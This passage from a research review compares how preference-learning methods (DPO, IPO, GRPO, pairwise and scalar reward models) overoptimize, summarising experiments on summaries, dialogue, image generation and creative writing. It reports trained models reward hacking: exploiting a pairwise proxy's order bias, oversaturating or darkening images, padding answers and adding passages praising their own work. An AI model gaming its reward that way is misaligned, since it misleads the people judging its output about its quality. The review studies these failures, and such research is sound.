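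Rafailov and colleagues built a toy task in which a small recurrent network moves through a branching tree by choosing one of three actions at each step. They trained the network on three example paths, then on a single preference between two of them. Under all three losses, training moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, although the DPO runs varied widely.

Measurements on language models partly agree. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected answers gradually declined under DPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that both probabilities can fall in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, even as the gap between them widens. Neither result alone shows harm, since the lost probability could go to equally good paraphrases.

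Some decline in the probability of chosen answers may be necessary. The reference policy has usually been trained on those answers, so their average implicit reward should fall as the new policy moves away from the reference policy. As this decline grew in Rafailov and colleagues' runs, the win rate first rose and then fell.

### Why offline data restrain the policy weakly

DPO derives from an objective with a KL penalty, so one might expect its loss to hold the policy back. Nguyen and colleagues examine why it doesn't hold it back enough. With ρ for the margin divided by β, and f for the loss as a function of the margin, the loss near the start of training is approximately

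f(0) + f′(0) · β · E[ρ] + ½ f″(0) · β² · E[ρ²]

The second term pushes the margin up because f′(0) is negative, and the third limits the margin's size. When the compared answers come from the current policy, the gradient of the third term is provably proportional to the gradient of the KL distance, so the term acts as a KL penalty. This proportionality fails for a fixed dataset once the policy has moved, and the third term can then push down the probabilities of both answers in a pair. Nguyen and colleagues propose that this failure is a cause of overoptimization, but that remains a hypothesis.

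Their remedy weights each pair based on how likely the current policy is to write its two answers, relative to the reference policy. They limit the weights to keep training stable. At β = 0.01, the policy settled at a √KL of about 5.5, or 30 nats, and its gold win rate did not decline. This result supports the hypothesis, but it can also be explained partly by early stopping, because the weights shrink and training fades out as the policy moves away from the answers in the data.

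### Updating the reference policy

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, instead updated the reference policy during training. Their "trust region" methods use either a soft update, which mixes a fraction α of the current policy's parameters into the reference after every step, or a hard update, which replaces the reference with the current policy every τ steps.

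Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that a fall in the probability of chosen answers becomes hard to reverse through training once the curvature of the DPO loss has nearly vanished. The curvature depends on σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and only 0.018 at a margin of 4. A hard update returns every margin to 0 and restores the curvature. They present this explanation as a hypothesis, and their experiments test whether the remedy works, not whether curvature is the cause.

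To see how quality changed with KL distance, they trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on a dialogue dataset at several values of β. They measured KL distance from the original fine-tuned model, not from the moving reference. GPT-4 scored answers to 150 provocative prompts from 1 to 10 on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low KL distances, the standard and trust-region methods scored about the same. As the distance grew, the standard methods' scores peaked lower and declined earlier than those of the trust-region methods. The average scores were all between about 6.3 and 7.2, so the differences were modest.

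Direct comparisons gave mixed results. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred the 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained with hard updates every 512 steps in 47.4% of comparisons and the plain DPO policy in 42.0%, with the rest tied. At 12 billion parameters, plain DPO won slightly more often than either trust-region version. Updating the reference too quickly hurt the 2.8-billion-parameter policy, which lost 75.4% of comparisons with α = 0.8.

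But α = 0.8 worked well for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 to compare answers. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 18.2% with DPO to 27.3%, and from 14.4% with IPO to 29.5%. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the baseline figures from an earlier paper whose set-up they copied, so small differences in training could account for part of the gain.

The KL results suggest that distance from the starting policy is not harmful in itself. Two policies at the same distance can differ in quality depending on which answers gained probability, as in the three-answer example.

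### When a separate reward model helps

A DPO policy contains a reward model, so it isn't obvious that training a separate one helps. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare DPO with training a scalar reward model and then training a policy against it. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with a true scalar reward, and they use that reward to evaluate each policy on the KL-penalized objective from which DPO is derived.

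With unlimited data and perfect optimization, the outcome depends on what each network can represent:

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy network represent the best policy? | Proven result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
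| No | No | Equal if both can represent the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

In the second case, the two-stage method learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the network can represent, while DPO fits the preferences directly and may produce a worse policy. In the third case, the reward model loses information that DPO would have kept.

These theorems concern final policies and don't predict a rise and fall. Unlimited comparisons drawn from the reference policy would also cover every answer it can produce, which would remove the gap that Rafailov and colleagues blame for the decline.

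Shi and colleagues also prove a theorem about limited data, using a task in which the policy writes two tokens and the reward for the first depends on only k of d features. A reward model can take advantage of this simplicity, but the policy can't because its probabilities for the first token must also account for the rewards of every possible second token, which can involve all d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's error is at most of order √(k log d / n), ignoring minor factors, while the policy's error is at least of order d/n.

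When d = 10,000 and k = 10, reaching a fixed error takes on the order of 100 comparisons for the reward model and 10,000 for the policy, ignoring constants. The reward model's error bound shrinks more slowly as n grows, so its advantage would disappear at around a million comparisons. The paper also proves a bound of order k log d / n for a reward model fitted by a method that needs more computation, and that reward model would keep its advantage as n grows.

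Shi and colleagues tested the prediction with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. They trained one copy as a separate reward model and another with DPO, then compared the reward model with the DPO policy's implicit reward. The separate reward model did better as the data became scarcer, for general preference and for safety. The experiment measures how well each method learns the reward from a fixed dataset, not how far a policy can optimize against the learned reward before quality falls.

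## The view that pairwise preference models overoptimize in the same way

The main evidence that pairwise preference models overoptimize like scalar reward models comes from experiments that Tang and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind in 2024. They measured how a policy's true quality changes as it optimizes against a pairwise preference model, and they present the resulting curves as the pairwise counterpart of the scalar curves that Gao and colleagues published in 2022. They ran the experiments to learn why online training, in which the policy writes the answers that a judge compares, usually gives better policies than offline training on a fixed set of answers.

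### Online and offline training from the same labels

The team used four public datasets of paired answers: the Reddit summaries, two sets of Anthropic dialogues (one on helpfulness, one on harmlessness), and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model on the original labels, then used it to relabel every pair.

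The main runs started from a 770-million-parameter policy, fine-tuned on the answers in all four datasets, both chosen and rejected. The team then trained it in two ways:

- Online, they first trained a 770-million-parameter pairwise proxy on the gold labels. At each step the policy wrote pairs of new answers, the proxy picked the better answer in each pair, and the policy learned from those choices.
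- Offline, the policy learned directly from the gold-labelled pairs, with no proxy.

Both used the IPO loss, which in its standard form pulls the difference between the log-ratios log(π_θ/π_ref) of the chosen and rejected answers towards 1/(2β). A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced online IPO with this target in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. Tang and colleagues print the target as β/2, which would make a larger β loosen the constraint, although they say a larger β tightens it. They also print the ratio inside the KL distance upside down, which would make the distance negative. Both appear to be misprints, and the version of IPO in their appendix agrees with a target of 1/(2β).

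The team measured each checkpoint's win rate against the policy trained on the gold model. With 2,048 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. They estimated KL distance using one answer to each of 256 prompts.

### A flaw that only a pairwise model can have

The proxy's output depended partly on the order in which it read the two answers. Randomizing the order during the proxy's training reduced this bias but didn't remove it. Tang and colleagues found that online training easily exploited the remaining bias, and reported that this could lead to unintended behaviour.

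They fixed the problem by running the proxy twice on each pair, once in each order. If r(x, y₁, y₂) is the probability the proxy gives to y₁ when y₁ comes first, then y₁ wins when

r(x, y₁, y₂) − r(x, y₂, y₁) > 0

Suppose the proxy returns 0.60 for answer A when A comes first, and 0.55 for answer B when B comes first. Each answer would win if it came first. Subtracting B's score from A's gives 0.05, so with this difference as the score, A wins in either order.

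A scalar reward model can't make this mistake because it scores one answer at a time. The published pairwise curves therefore describe a model in which the team had already fixed the most obvious weakness that scalar models don't share. The fix also discards the proxy's confidence, since differences of 0.05 and 0.9 both count as a win.

### The measured curves

On all four datasets, the gold win rate rose and then fell as KL distance grew, with both online and offline training. Online training generally gave a higher win rate at the same KL distance, and its peak win rate was higher on every dataset. The difference in peak win rate was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for Chatbot Arena and harmlessness.

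Two differences in the setup should have helped offline training. Offline policies learned from the gold labels, while online policies learned from a small model's imitation of them. The team also ran online training with only one setting, a β of 0.1 for 4,000 steps, but pooled offline results from three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths. This gave offline training more chances to produce a good policy at any given distance, so uneven tuning is unlikely to explain the online advantage.

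The pooling matters more for the shape of the offline curve. Points at large KL distances may come from runs with a higher learning rate or more steps than the points near the peak. If so, the fall is partly due to different training settings, and a single offline run may not follow the same curve. The online results don't have this problem, because every point on a dataset's curve comes from the same setting.

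### Why the win rate falls

Tang and colleagues tested the proxy on pairs that the policy generated during online training, using the gold model's choices as the correct labels. The proxy became less accurate as training went on. They attribute this to the policy moving away from the responses in the proxy's training data, and think it partly explains the fall in win rate. Gao and colleagues had given a similar explanation for scalar models, so this result supports the view that pairwise and scalar models fail for the same reason.

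The measurement is fairly coarse because the team sampled 64 pairs at each of ten points in training. An accuracy of 75% at one point would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The policy's two answers to a prompt may also have become more alike as training progressed. Similar answers are harder to rank, so accuracy could fall even if the proxy were no worse at judging unfamiliar text.

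Lower accuracy alone doesn't explain why quality falls rather than levelling off. As with scalar proxies, purely random mistakes would usually slow improvement, not reverse it. Tang and colleagues did not examine whether their proxies' mistakes favoured particular kinds of answer.

The offline decline needs a different explanation, since offline training used no proxy. In all the runs, the chosen answers in the dataset became less likely during training, most sharply in the offline runs. This matches what Rafailov and colleagues found for direct alignment, where probability can move to answers that the data don't cover.

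The offline runs also provide a roughly scalar comparison. Tang and colleagues note that an offline policy, through its implicit reward, is a preference model built from single-answer scores. Their online runs optimized against a pairwise model and their offline runs fitted a scalar one, yet scores from the same gold judge rose and then fell in both. This suggests that neither format is necessary for the pattern. The comparison can't show which format resists overoptimization better, because the two sets of runs also used answers from different sources.

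### How much depends on where the answers come from

The most informative test kept the judge fixed and changed only the order of the training data. The team saved every pair of answers from an online run, along with the proxy's choice in each pair. Offline training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run almost exactly, because the policy starts from the same place and receives the same updates. The team then shuffled the pairs and trained new policies on them, pooling results across several learning rates and values of β.

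Shuffling removed most of the online policies' advantage over ordinary offline policies, even though the prompts, answers and labels stayed the same. The probable exception was Chatbot Arena, where shuffled data came much closer to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm on any dataset where the team tried it, which suggests that the answers only need to be roughly what the current policy would write.

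These results show that the height of an overoptimization curve depends on more than the judge. The same pairwise proxy labelled the same pairs in both cases, but the curves differed considerably. Any difference between a pairwise curve and a scalar curve from another experiment could therefore come from how the training answers reached the policy.

The team also tested whether better answers would help offline training. They took pairs of answers generated by the final online policies, labeled them with the gold model, and trained new policies on them from the original starting point. Win rates rose slightly and then stayed low. In theory, offline IPO should produce a policy that improves on the one that generated the data. This assumes the data could contain any answer, but a well-trained policy generates only a narrow range of them.

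Two more datasets helped to separate the effect of answer quality from the effect of closeness to the starting policy. One paired the starting policy's answers with answers from a policy 800 steps into online training, and the other paired answers from step 800 with answers from step 4,000. Offline training did better on the first dataset, even though the second contained stronger answers. The original dataset was also hard to improve on, probably because the starting policy had been trained on its answers.

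The results were more mixed when the team changed the loss to raise the probability of the better answer in each pair without lowering that of the other. Online training still did better on two of three datasets, but offline training on the shuffled online pairs now roughly matched it. The order of the pairs may therefore matter only for losses that compare two answers, such as IPO.

Later work suggests that the online advantage has little to do with pairwise judges. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) studied the same gap with scalar reward models in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They trained the reward model on the same comparisons as the offline policy and used the DPO loss for both online and offline training. Like Shi and colleagues, they suggest that a reward model can learn more easily from limited data than a policy can. Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging an answer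 is often simpler than writing one. If they are right, the higher online peaks in the 2024 experiment are not evidence that comparing two answers makes a judge more robust.

### Classification accuracy and policy size

Tang and colleagues also tested whether policies that are better at telling good answers from bad ones write better answers. They used each policy's implicit reward to judge the dataset's pairs. Offline policies agreed with the gold model on 60% to 70% of the pairs. Online policies agreed on slightly fewer than half, yet their answers had higher win rates. Among the offline policies alone, accuracy and win rate were almost unrelated. Higher accuracy on these pairs therefore does not mean that a policy is safer to keep optimizing.

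The team trained policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters with the same 770-million-parameter proxy to see whether larger policies would avoid overoptimization. The 3-billion-parameter policies reached higher win rates than the 770-million-parameter ones, but their win rates still peaked at a similar KL distance and then fell. Gao and colleagues had found the same with scalar proxies and policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

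This is the closest quantitative match between the scalar and pairwise experiments, but it is approximate. Each policy's KL distance is measured from its own starting policy, and these differed. For the 3-billion-parameter policies, the team estimated KL distance from only 32 prompts. Larger policies also trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the proxy is the limiting factor, because a larger policy doesn't prevent the decline. That explanation fits the online runs. But offline, where the policy is its own reward model, Rafailov and colleagues found that larger policies overoptimized less. The two teams used different models and tasks, and their results don't explain the disagreement.

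### Six offline losses with similar peaks

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a related experiment, by nearly the same team, that varied the loss. The paper starts from m, the margin between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, and shows that many functions used to train classifiers can turn this margin into an offline training loss. DPO, IPO and SLiC are three such losses, and the paper adds three more.

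| Loss | Formula | Curvature divided by slope at m = 0 | Effect once m passes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.5 | Keeps increasing the margin, more weakly |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 1 | Keeps increasing the margin, more weakly |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^m)² | 0.5 | Keeps increasing the margin, more weakly |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | 0 | Stops |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − m)² | 1 | Stops |
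| Squared (IPO) | (m − 1)² | 1 | Pulls the margin back |

The squared loss here has a target twice as large as in the online experiment, which is equivalent to using a different β.

The team trained policies on Reddit summaries that an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model had relabelled. For each loss, they tried β values from 0.01 to 100 and saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps for 20,000 steps. The opponent was again a policy trained online against the gold model.

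With all six losses, the win rate rose and then fell. The best win rates were similar and came at about the same KL distance, but at different values of β. The squared and truncated squared losses did best with β at about 1, while the others mostly did best at about 10. With the logistic loss, a β of 0.01 let the policy move far from its starting point and get worse, while a β of 100 kept it too close to improve much.

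The losses' behavior near the starting point explains part of this difference. While the margin is small, every smooth loss behaves like the squared loss with its β multiplied by the ratio in the third column. DPO should therefore need twice the β of IPO for the same restraint, and the exponential loss should need the same β as the squared loss. However, the best β for the exponential loss was closer to ten times as large. The rest of the difference probably comes from larger margins, where the exponential loss keeps pushing the two answers apart and the squared loss pulls them back together.

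β also controls KL distance only loosely. *Generalized Preference Optimization* tracked KL distance alongside the squared difference in log-ratios, which is the quantity that offline losses restrain near the start of training. The two moved together when β was large and came apart when it was small. Even where they moved together, KL distance ranged from about 0.3 to 32 nats while the squared quantity went from about 0.03 to 3. A small slip in the quantity that training controls can therefore mean a large change in KL distance.

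The six curves line up by KL distance and not by β, so the choice of offline loss seems to matter less than how far the policy has moved. Precision is limited because each win rate came from 256 prompts and has a standard error of about 3 percentage points near 50%. None of these policies was optimized against a pairwise proxy, since all six losses fit an implicit scalar reward and only the gold judge compared two answers together. The experiment shows that the familiar curve for scalar rewards also appears when a pairwise judge measures gold performance. This helps in interpreting win rates but doesn't test how a pairwise proxy fails.

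### Whether a similar shape means similar overoptimization

Tang and colleagues did not train a policy against a scalar proxy. They acknowledge that replacing the pairwise model with a scalar one would have been a more controlled test, but they suggest it for the narrower question of why the proxy classified pairs more accurately than the policies did. The claim that pairwise and scalar models overoptimize in the same way therefore rests on comparing Tang and colleagues' curves with Gao and colleagues' scalar ones, although the two experiments differed in many ways besides the type of model.

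The difference in training algorithms could affect how far the policies travel. Gao and colleagues' main runs used PPO with no KL penalty, whereas IPO has a restraint built into its loss. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the exact solution of online IPO satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ π)/β)

where p(y ≻ π) is the probability that answer y beats an answer drawn from the policy itself. On average, a policy beats itself half the time, so the average exponent is 1/(2β). The normalizing constant can only reduce the KL distance from there, which means that the exact solution lies at most 1/(2β) nats from the reference policy. For β = 0.1, the limit is 5 nats. Real training can overshoot this, but PPO without a penalty has no such limit to begin with. The scalar and pairwise curves may therefore cover different ranges of optimization even though both have a peak.

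Another limitation is that the team used only the training portion of each dataset, so the proxy judged new answers to prompts it had been trained on. It would probably be less accurate on unfamiliar prompts, and the decline might begin earlier. The experiment can't show whether a scalar proxy would lose more or less accuracy on unfamiliar prompts.

The models were also small, and Tang and colleagues caution that more capable ones might behave differently. But overoptimization against pairwise judges isn't limited to models of that size. In 2026, Liu and colleagues found severe reward hacking with one of their 8-billion-parameter pairwise judges. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025) found a similar rise and fall outside language, in models that generate movement. Their performance eventually declined as KL distance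 grew, and more preference data gave better performance at the same distance.

The rise-and-fall pattern appears with scalar models, pairwise models and direct alignment. Almost any learned objective will produce it if its errors grow as the policy leaves the training data, so it is weak evidence about any one kind of judge. Two judges could both produce the pattern while one allowed twice the improvement, or ten times the KL distance, before the peak. To tell whether they overoptimize to the same degree, we would need to compare the height and position of the peaks and the steepness of the decline under the same conditions. Tang and colleagues fitted no formula to their curves, so there are no pairwise coefficients to compare with the scalar ones.

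Calandriello and colleagues compared scalar and pairwise training on the same task, but measured only the final policies. They trained a scalar reward model and a pairwise preference model, each with 3 billion parameters, on about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries, and trained 770-million-parameter policies against each. Two of the methods, online IPO and Nash-MD-PG, used the pairwise model. With PaLM 2, a Google language model, as the judge, the online IPO policy beat the policy trained on scalar rewards in 79% of comparisons, and the Nash-MD-PG policy beat it in 73%.

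These large margins don't show that one kind of judge is better to optimize against, because the tuning was unequal. The team chose the scalar policy from six penalty strengths after 10,000 steps of training. For online IPO, they chose among checkpoints up to 30,000 steps at five penalty strengths, based on the win rate against that same scalar policy. The training algorithms also differed, which can produce a sizeable gap even when the judge is the same. Online IPO beat Nash-MD-PG in 62% of comparisons, although both used the pairwise model.

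A small change to Tang and colleagues' design would allow a cleaner test. Their online training uses only which answer won, not the size of the preference. A scalar proxy trained on the same gold labels could pick the winner by scoring both answers. With the same policy, prompts, loss and opponent, the two runs would differ only in the form of the judge, and their peaks could be compared directly.

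## The view that rewards from comparisons resist exploitation

Some researchers attribute part of reward hacking to the use of absolute scores as rewards. A scalar reward model may give similar answers scores that differ by meaningless amounts, yet training still optimizes for those differences. A comparison only indicates which answer is better. A win rate also can't exceed 1, so the policy gains nothing by pushing an answer's score far above what it needs to win, and a bounded reward limits how far a KL-penalized policy should move from its reference policy.

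The argument concerns a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy produces a group of answers and the reward model rates them. GRPO turns each reward R into an advantage, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) make the fullest version of the argument in *Pref-GRPO*, a project on text-to-image models. They found that scalar reward models often give almost identical scores to images from the same prompt. The standard deviation of these scores is then tiny, and dividing by it enlarges trivial gaps, an effect they call an illusory advantage. They also argue that it is easier to say which of two similar images is better than to give each a well-calibrated score.

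### Four nearly equal scores

Suppose a scalar model gives four answers the scores 7.01, 7.02, 7.02 and 7.03. The table compares these scores with four that differ widely. Both sets produce the same win rates, which the table also lists, counting a tie as half a win.

| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.01, 7.02, 7.02, 7.03 | 7.02 | 0.0071 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
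| 4, 7, 7, 10 | 7 | 2.12 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| Win rates: 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 0.354 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |

A reward gap of 0.01 has the same effect on training as a gap of 3. If the smaller gap comes from a slight bias towards dark images, training pushes the policy towards darker images as strongly as it would towards a real improvement.

However, hard wins magnify the same noise. The answer that scored 7.03 beats every other answer, so its win rate is 1, as it would be with a score of 10. Wang and colleagues also divide win rates by their standard deviation, so all three rows end with the same advantages.

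Recording the strength of each preference doesn't solve the problem by itself. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best of the four close answers would have an average win probability of 0.503 and the worst 0.497. Those values show that the answers are almost equal, but dividing by their standard deviation brings the advantages back to 1.41 and −1.41. For near-ties, keeping the probabilities and dropping the division would help more than switching from scores to hard wins.

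Wang and colleagues support their argument by showing that the size of a GRPO update contains the factor 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. But the gaps between scores shrink along with σ, so advantages have a standard deviation of 1 in every group whose rewards differ at all. Near-ties therefore get the same weight as real differences rather than unusually large updates. This equal weighting is a problem when most groups contain near-ties.

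Using win rates as rewards reduces the effect of large scoring errors. Suppose seven of eight answers score close to 7 and the reward model mistakenly gives the eighth a 30. If scores are the rewards, the overrated answer has an advantage of about 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight, and the other seven all get about −0.38. If win rates are the rewards and there are no ties, the top answer gets 1.53 whether it scored 30 or 7.1, and the other seven get distinct advantages according to their rank. The overrated answer is still rewarded most, but the reduction in its advantage could matter because rare, extreme overestimates are one possible cause of overoptimization.

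### The same image model with scores and with wins

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an openly available image generator, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. When they used HPSv2, a scalar model, as the reward, its scores kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, another scalar model, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. HPSv2 gave more tightly clustered scores and failed sooner, as expected from the argument, but two reward models are too few to establish a trend.

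In their own method, a pairwise model called UnifiedReward-Think compares the images in each group, and each image's reward is its win rate. They report that this avoided both the oversaturation and the darkening. The extra comparisons raised the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

This method changes both the reward model and the way its judgments become rewards. To separate their effects, the team ran a third version, which scored the images with UnifiedReward as before but compared the scores within each group and trained the policy on the resulting win rates. This substantially reduced the drift towards dark images.

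The improvement can't be due to a pairwise model, because this version didn't use one. The same scalar model scored each image alone and ranked the images in the same order. Only the objective, the quantity the policy is trained to maximize, changed.

The final models' results divide the credit differently:

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
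| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

UniGenBench, which the team built, and GenEval test how well images match their prompts. The other two columns are learned measures of image quality. On UniGenBench, turning scores into win rates added 0.7 points, and switching to the pairwise model added another 5.1. The objective may therefore explain much of the reduction in visible hacking, but most of the benchmark gain came with the pairwise model. UnifiedReward-Think is a different model and may just judge images better, so that gain doesn't show that comparing images is better than scoring them.

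The final scores suggest that win rates do not reduce hacking merely by making the policy optimize the proxy less. The policy trained on win rates reached an average UnifiedReward score of 3.20, while the policy trained directly on those scores reached 3.14.

The evidence for the hacking itself is weaker. It consists mainly of sample images from different points in training. The team applied independent measures only to the final models, and some of these don't show the damage. The policy trained on HPSv2 tended to produce oversaturated images, yet it beat the starting model on PickScore and on the aesthetic score. Its UniGenBench score, however, fell by 2.5 points. Because no gold judge scored the policies trained on either kind of reward throughout training, it is impossible to say whether win rates removed the peak in the gold score or moved it to a later step.

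The team also tested the effect of errors in the comparisons by randomly reversing 10% of the outcomes. The policy lost 1.5 points on UniGenBench but stayed well ahead of those trained on scores. However, random errors partly cancel out, and the test doesn't cover a consistent bias, such as one towards dark images.

### A pairwise judge for creative writing

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward in a language model. Its pairwise judge, built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, first writes criteria suited to the prompt, then critiques two answers and scores each from 0 to 10.

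During training, the policy writes a group of answers and the algorithm picks one at random as a reference. An answer gets a reward of +1 if the judge scores it above the reference and −1 otherwise. The algorithm uses these rewards directly as advantages, without dividing by a standard deviation. A barely better answer still gets the full +1. The algorithm discards a prompt if almost all of its answers win or almost all lose, partly because the policy might otherwise learn superficial patterns that the judge overrates.

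The team trained the same base model both with this system and with a scalar reward model and GRPO. They measured two known forms of reward hacking in creative writing: excessive length, and added passages in which the model justifies or praises its own work.

| Measure | Pairwise judge | Scalar reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an answer | 1,292 | 1,872 |
| Average length of redundant explanation | 58 | 417 |
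| Score from a separate evaluation model | 3.84 | 2.83 |

The redundant explanations account for about 60% of the difference in length. The pairwise judge's accuracy can't explain the result, since the judge agreed with human preferences less often than the scalar model did on creative-writing pairs (57.5% compared with 64.7%).

The team trained the separate evaluation model, a scalar reward model, on human preferences between answers to the test prompts. They tracked its scores throughout training, and the policy trained with the pairwise judge scored higher and more steadily. This is close to scoring with a gold judge, except that the evaluation model didn't label the data for either reward model. The team also compared the policies by training progress rather than at equal KL distances, so one policy may have moved further from its starting point than the other.

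The two training runs differed in several ways besides the use of comparisons:

- The pairwise judge wrote a critique before scoring, while the scalar model returned only a number.
- The scalar model learned from about 200,000 preference pairs on many subjects. The pairwise judge learned from about 10,000 writing pairs that the team had filtered for quality, and started from critiques written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
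- The pairwise run used fixed rewards of +1 and −1, while GRPO normalized the scalar scores.
- The pairwise algorithm discarded prompts with lopsided results.

Any of these could have reduced the padding. A run that converted the scalar model's scores into wins against a random reference, as in the image experiment, would have shown how much the form of the reward contributed to the reduction.

The size of the gap also depended on the starting model. Early in the scalar run from the base model, some answers became gibberish, so part of the large gap reflects a run that was breaking down. When training started from a fine-tuned model, the evaluation scores were much closer, at 3.93 for the policy trained with the pairwise judge and 3.69 for the one trained with the scalar model. Human evaluators compared these two policies on 166 prompts and preferred the pairwise-trained one on 28 and the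 scalar-trained one on 18, a difference that could easily arise by chance. They rated the rest as equal.

WritingBench, a public benchmark graded by a language model, gave the opposite ranking. Of the policies trained from the base model, the one trained with scalar rewards scored 8.87 and the one trained with pairwise rewards scored 8.29. Jia and colleagues think reward hacking inflated the higher score, since the policy that received it had produced gibberish.

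*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), another project on creative writing, also claims that comparisons reduce hacking such as verbosity. It cites *Writing-Zero* among its reasons for using a pairwise judge, but its experiments don't test the claim, because they compare the trained policies with the starting models and other developers' models, not with a policy trained on scalar rewards.

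Their reward also penalizes length directly. An answer gets +2 for winning a comparison and −2 for losing, and a short-form answer that runs too long can lose up to 5 more points. A winning answer that is far too long can therefore end with −3, less than a losing answer of acceptable length. If the trained policies write concisely, the penalty could be the reason. Wei and colleagues report only final results, and they test long-form writing on WritingBench. Their claim therefore adds little to the evidence from Jia and colleagues.

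### Answers as vectors

Another version of the view is that scalar reward models can be exploited because they give each answer a single score. An answer can be accurate but unhelpful, or pleasant but wrong, and one score does not distinguish these cases. A policy can then raise its score by improving the quality that most affects it while neglecting the others.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, developed an alternative called the general preference model. It represents each answer as a vector, a list of numbers arranged in k pairs. With one pair per answer, (a, b), the model compares answers i and j using

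s(i, j) = a_i b_j − b_i a_j

P(i beats j) = σ(s(i, j))

Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of s, a property called antisymmetry. The probabilities that i beats j and that j beats i therefore add up to 1, and the order of the answers can't affect the result. If b is 1 for every answer, s(i, j) becomes a_i − a_j, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If each answer has more than one (a, b) pair, the model calculates a score for each pair and adds up the scores, using weights that depend on the prompt.

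The vectors can also represent cycles. Suppose answers A, B and C have vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. Then s(A, B), s(B, C) and s(C, A) are all about 0.87, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 70%.

Unlike most pairwise models, the network encodes each answer separately and compares only the resulting vectors. It can therefore compare every pair among eight answers after encoding each answer once.

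The general preference model chose correctly every time on test data that Zhang and colleagues built to contain cycles, while a Bradley–Terry model was right 50% to 63% of the time. The general preference model was also more accurate on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, scoring 82.3% against 74.9% with 2 billion parameters and 91.9% against 90.6% with 8 billion.

Its advantage was less clear when the team used it to train policies. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using two algorithms and reward models of two sizes. After each round, GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' answers with reference answers. By the third round, policies trained with the general preference model had higher raw win rates than those trained with the scalar model in all four comparisons. But their answers were also longer in all four, and their win rates were lower after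 adjusting for length.

In one 8-billion-parameter run, the average answer grew from 1,850 tokens after the first round to 3,249 after the third. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 36.0% to 40.8%, then fell to 39.0%. The win rate in the matching scalar run also fell in the last round, from 41.8% to 40.4%, but its answers averaged under 2,000 tokens. The richer preference model did not stop the policy from padding its answers and may have made the padding worse.

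### Separate advantages and a drift monitor

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, kept this preference model but changed how the policy learns from it. For each of the k pairs, which they call dimensions, they calculate each answer's average score against the rest of its group. They normalize each dimension separately before combining the results, because simply adding up the scores lets the dimension with the largest values dominate.

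In one experiment, researchers trained a scalar reward model and a general preference model on the same data, then used each to train the same Llama 3 model with online reinforcement learning. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after three passes through the prompts was 56.5% with the preference model and 41.9% with scalar rewards and GRPO. Answers from the preference-model run were also shorter, averaging 1,600 tokens compared with 1,893. The scalar run had peaked before the third pass, so comparing the runs at that point makes the gap look larger than comparing their peaks would.

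Most of the gain came from using several dimensions. With one dimension, the win rate was 44.2%, close to the scalar result, and with three it was 56.5%. As the example with A, B and C shows, a single dimension can already represent a cycle, so the ability to represent cycles probably didn't cause the gain. Normalizing all three dimensions together lowered the win rate to 52.3% and lengthened the average answer to 2,104 tokens.

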